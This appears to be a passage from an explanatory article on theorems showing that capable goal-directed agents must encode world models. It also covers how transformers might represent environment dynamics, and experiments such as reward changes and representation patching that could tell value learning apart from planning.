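For a transition with probability 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that handles goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the perfect agent reveals it to within 0.14.

In the proof, a questioner finds out how often action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* by giving the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can start with the action "left" and then try *a* in *s* ten times, landing in *s′* at most k times, or it can start with "right" and land there more than k times in ten tries. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative, so its first action reveals which one that is.

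The questioner then repeats this for each k. If the true probability is 0.7, then in ten tries the agent lands in *s′* at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it begins with "right" when k is 6 and with "left" when k is 7. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7, and more tries give a finer estimate.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. They also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next state, because the choices of such agents contain no information about the size of any transition probability.

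*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is necessary for this kind of proof because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices carry no information about the environment.

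The theorem also holds for an agent with only partial observations, even if every state looks the same. Because the goals have no deadline, moving at random eventually completes the required tries, so only the first move matters. But the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to notice. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing the dynamics. A decision-making transformer is closer to the case where goals refer to observations, because it learns from observed states and rewards.

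Cifuentes also simplified the goals for agents that don't randomise. For example, the agent chooses between landing in *s′* once and missing it several times in a row. If the true probability of landing in *s′* is 0.2, the agent should prefer seven misses (probability 0.21) to one hit (0.20), but one hit to eight misses (0.17). From this switch alone, an observer can infer that the true probability is between 0.188 and 0.203.

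### When an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses what an agent must keep in memory, which neither theorem describes. It assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. After some history, the agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given observation, and the environment then carries out the actions.

Suppose the observation an agent is betting on has an 80% chance after one history and a 20% chance after another, and the agent's current observation is the same in both cases. If its memory is also the same, it must bet the same way in both, so over the two histories it will be wrong half the time. A wrong bet wins with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, a loss of 75%, so the agent loses at least 37.5% of its achievable success on average, however it bets. Nayebi generalises this argument into a bound, which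 shows that an agent whose average loss is small enough can't have a memory that merges many pairs of histories where the best bets are confident and opposite.

This is the closest of these results to a proof that an agent needs something like a belief state. Older theory had shown that an optimal agent *can* base its actions on one. But Nayebi stresses that the conclusion covers only the distinctions that the bets test. Even perfect answers to simple yes-or-no bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half. Recovering the probabilities themselves requires bets that offer a comparison with lotteries of known odds.

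In the three-environment bandit, whether an agent needs to identify the environment depends on which bets it is offered. An agent that has ruled out B can always choose the best arm without telling A from C. But it can't choose well between arm 2 and a lottery that wins 35% of the time, because arm 2 wins 20% of the time in A and 50% in C.

### Why the theorems and the value learners are compatible

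The SARSA agent of Liang and Lai does well with only 36 weights. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which don't apply to an agent that pursues a single reward in each environment and never receives another goal. The theorems don't directly cover a standard DPT either, because its input contains no goal.

The difference between learning values and learning a model also becomes smaller as the number of goals grows. If the goal is to be in state *s′* at the next step, the value of an action is the probability that it leads to *s′*. An agent that learned values for all such goals would therefore have stored the whole transition table. Its choices would reveal less about the table than its activations, because a choice shows only which action is best, not by how much. Probing can therefore find information about the environment that the procedure of Richens and colleagues would miss.

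The theorem can be extended to in-context learning. Suppose a transformer reads a long history from a new environment and then receives goals. If it is competent at enough of them, that environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from its choices, and it can only have learned them from the history. That would be an argument that the transformer infers the environment, in the broad sense that it extracts this information.

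The theorem still wouldn't locate a separate environment-inference step. A network could answer each bet by looking up the earlier tries of *a* in *s*, counting how many led to *s′*, and comparing the count with k. An induction head performs this kind of lookup. The network would satisfy the theorem without estimating the whole environment, so it would have no environment representation to swap between runs. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

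They also raise the objection that if researchers require an agent to behave sensibly when they alter its internal model, as in patching, they may be assuming the kind of causal model they set out to find. That objection would be fair against a proof that took such behaviour as a premise, but a patching experiment tests for the behaviour, and networks can fail the test.

### Changing the reward but not the dynamics

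A classic way to tell value learning from planning is to change the reward after the agent has learned to navigate its environment. For example, an agent might choose between two doors. The left door leads through a corridor to a room with a reward of 1, and the right door leads through another corridor to a room with a reward of 0.5. After enough experience, any competent agent goes left.

The experimenter now puts the agent directly in the right-hand room, which has started to pay 2, and then returns it to the doors. In a separate test, the rewards stay the same, but the experimenter puts the agent in each corridor in turn, where it finds that the corridors have swapped rooms. The best choice is now the right door in both tests. If each agent trusts the newest evidence, its choice depends on what it has stored:

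| What the agent uses | After the reward change | After the corridor change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Left | Left |
| Stored successor representation and rewards | Right | Left |
| Stored transition table and rewards | Right | Right |
| Values recomputed from the full history | Right | Right |

An agent that stores action values has out-of-date values for the doors, because it hasn't walked from them to the room since learning something new about the room. An agent that uses the successor representation can handle a new reward by multiplying its old expected visits by the new rewards. It fails when the corridors change, because its expected visits from the doors are then out of date.

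The last row makes this test hard to use on a transformer. A network that runs TD updates across its layers rereads the raw history in every forward pass. It combines the new reward with the old steps through the door and the corridor, and with at least three layers it can change its choice immediately. Animals and ordinary value learners fail the reward test because they can't reread their past like this. A transformer's choice of the right door is therefore not evidence that it estimates the environment, though choosing the left door would be evidence of stored values.

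Researchers have to examine the model's internals to distinguish the last two rows. If all rewards are removed from the history, a representation of the dynamics should survive, as Fang and Rajan's grid map largely did, while values should collapse. TD learning also predicts that the value of a state three steps from the reward will be zero until the third layer and then grow, and that the errors at the history tokens will change with each layer. There is no reason to expect an estimate of the layout to depend on the distance to the reward.

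The most decisive test would exchange the dynamics and keep the reward. A researcher could train a network on mazes that share squares and sensory codes but have different walls, then save the supposed layout representation from one maze. They would insert it into a run on a second maze, with the reward in a different place, and block access to the raw record of the second maze's transitions. If the network represents the layout separately, it should take the best route to the second maze's reward given the first maze's walls. Neither run contains the values for that combination, so transplanted values couldn't produce the route.

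A different training setup could also make such a representation more useful. In a standard DPT, the history includes rewards, so the network can compute values as it processes them. If the history contained only movements and the query token gave the reward's location, the history tokens could not contain values for that goal in advance. They could contain a layout that serves every goal, or the query token could search the raw transitions after it receives the goal. Masking the query token's access to the raw transitions would show which the network relies on.
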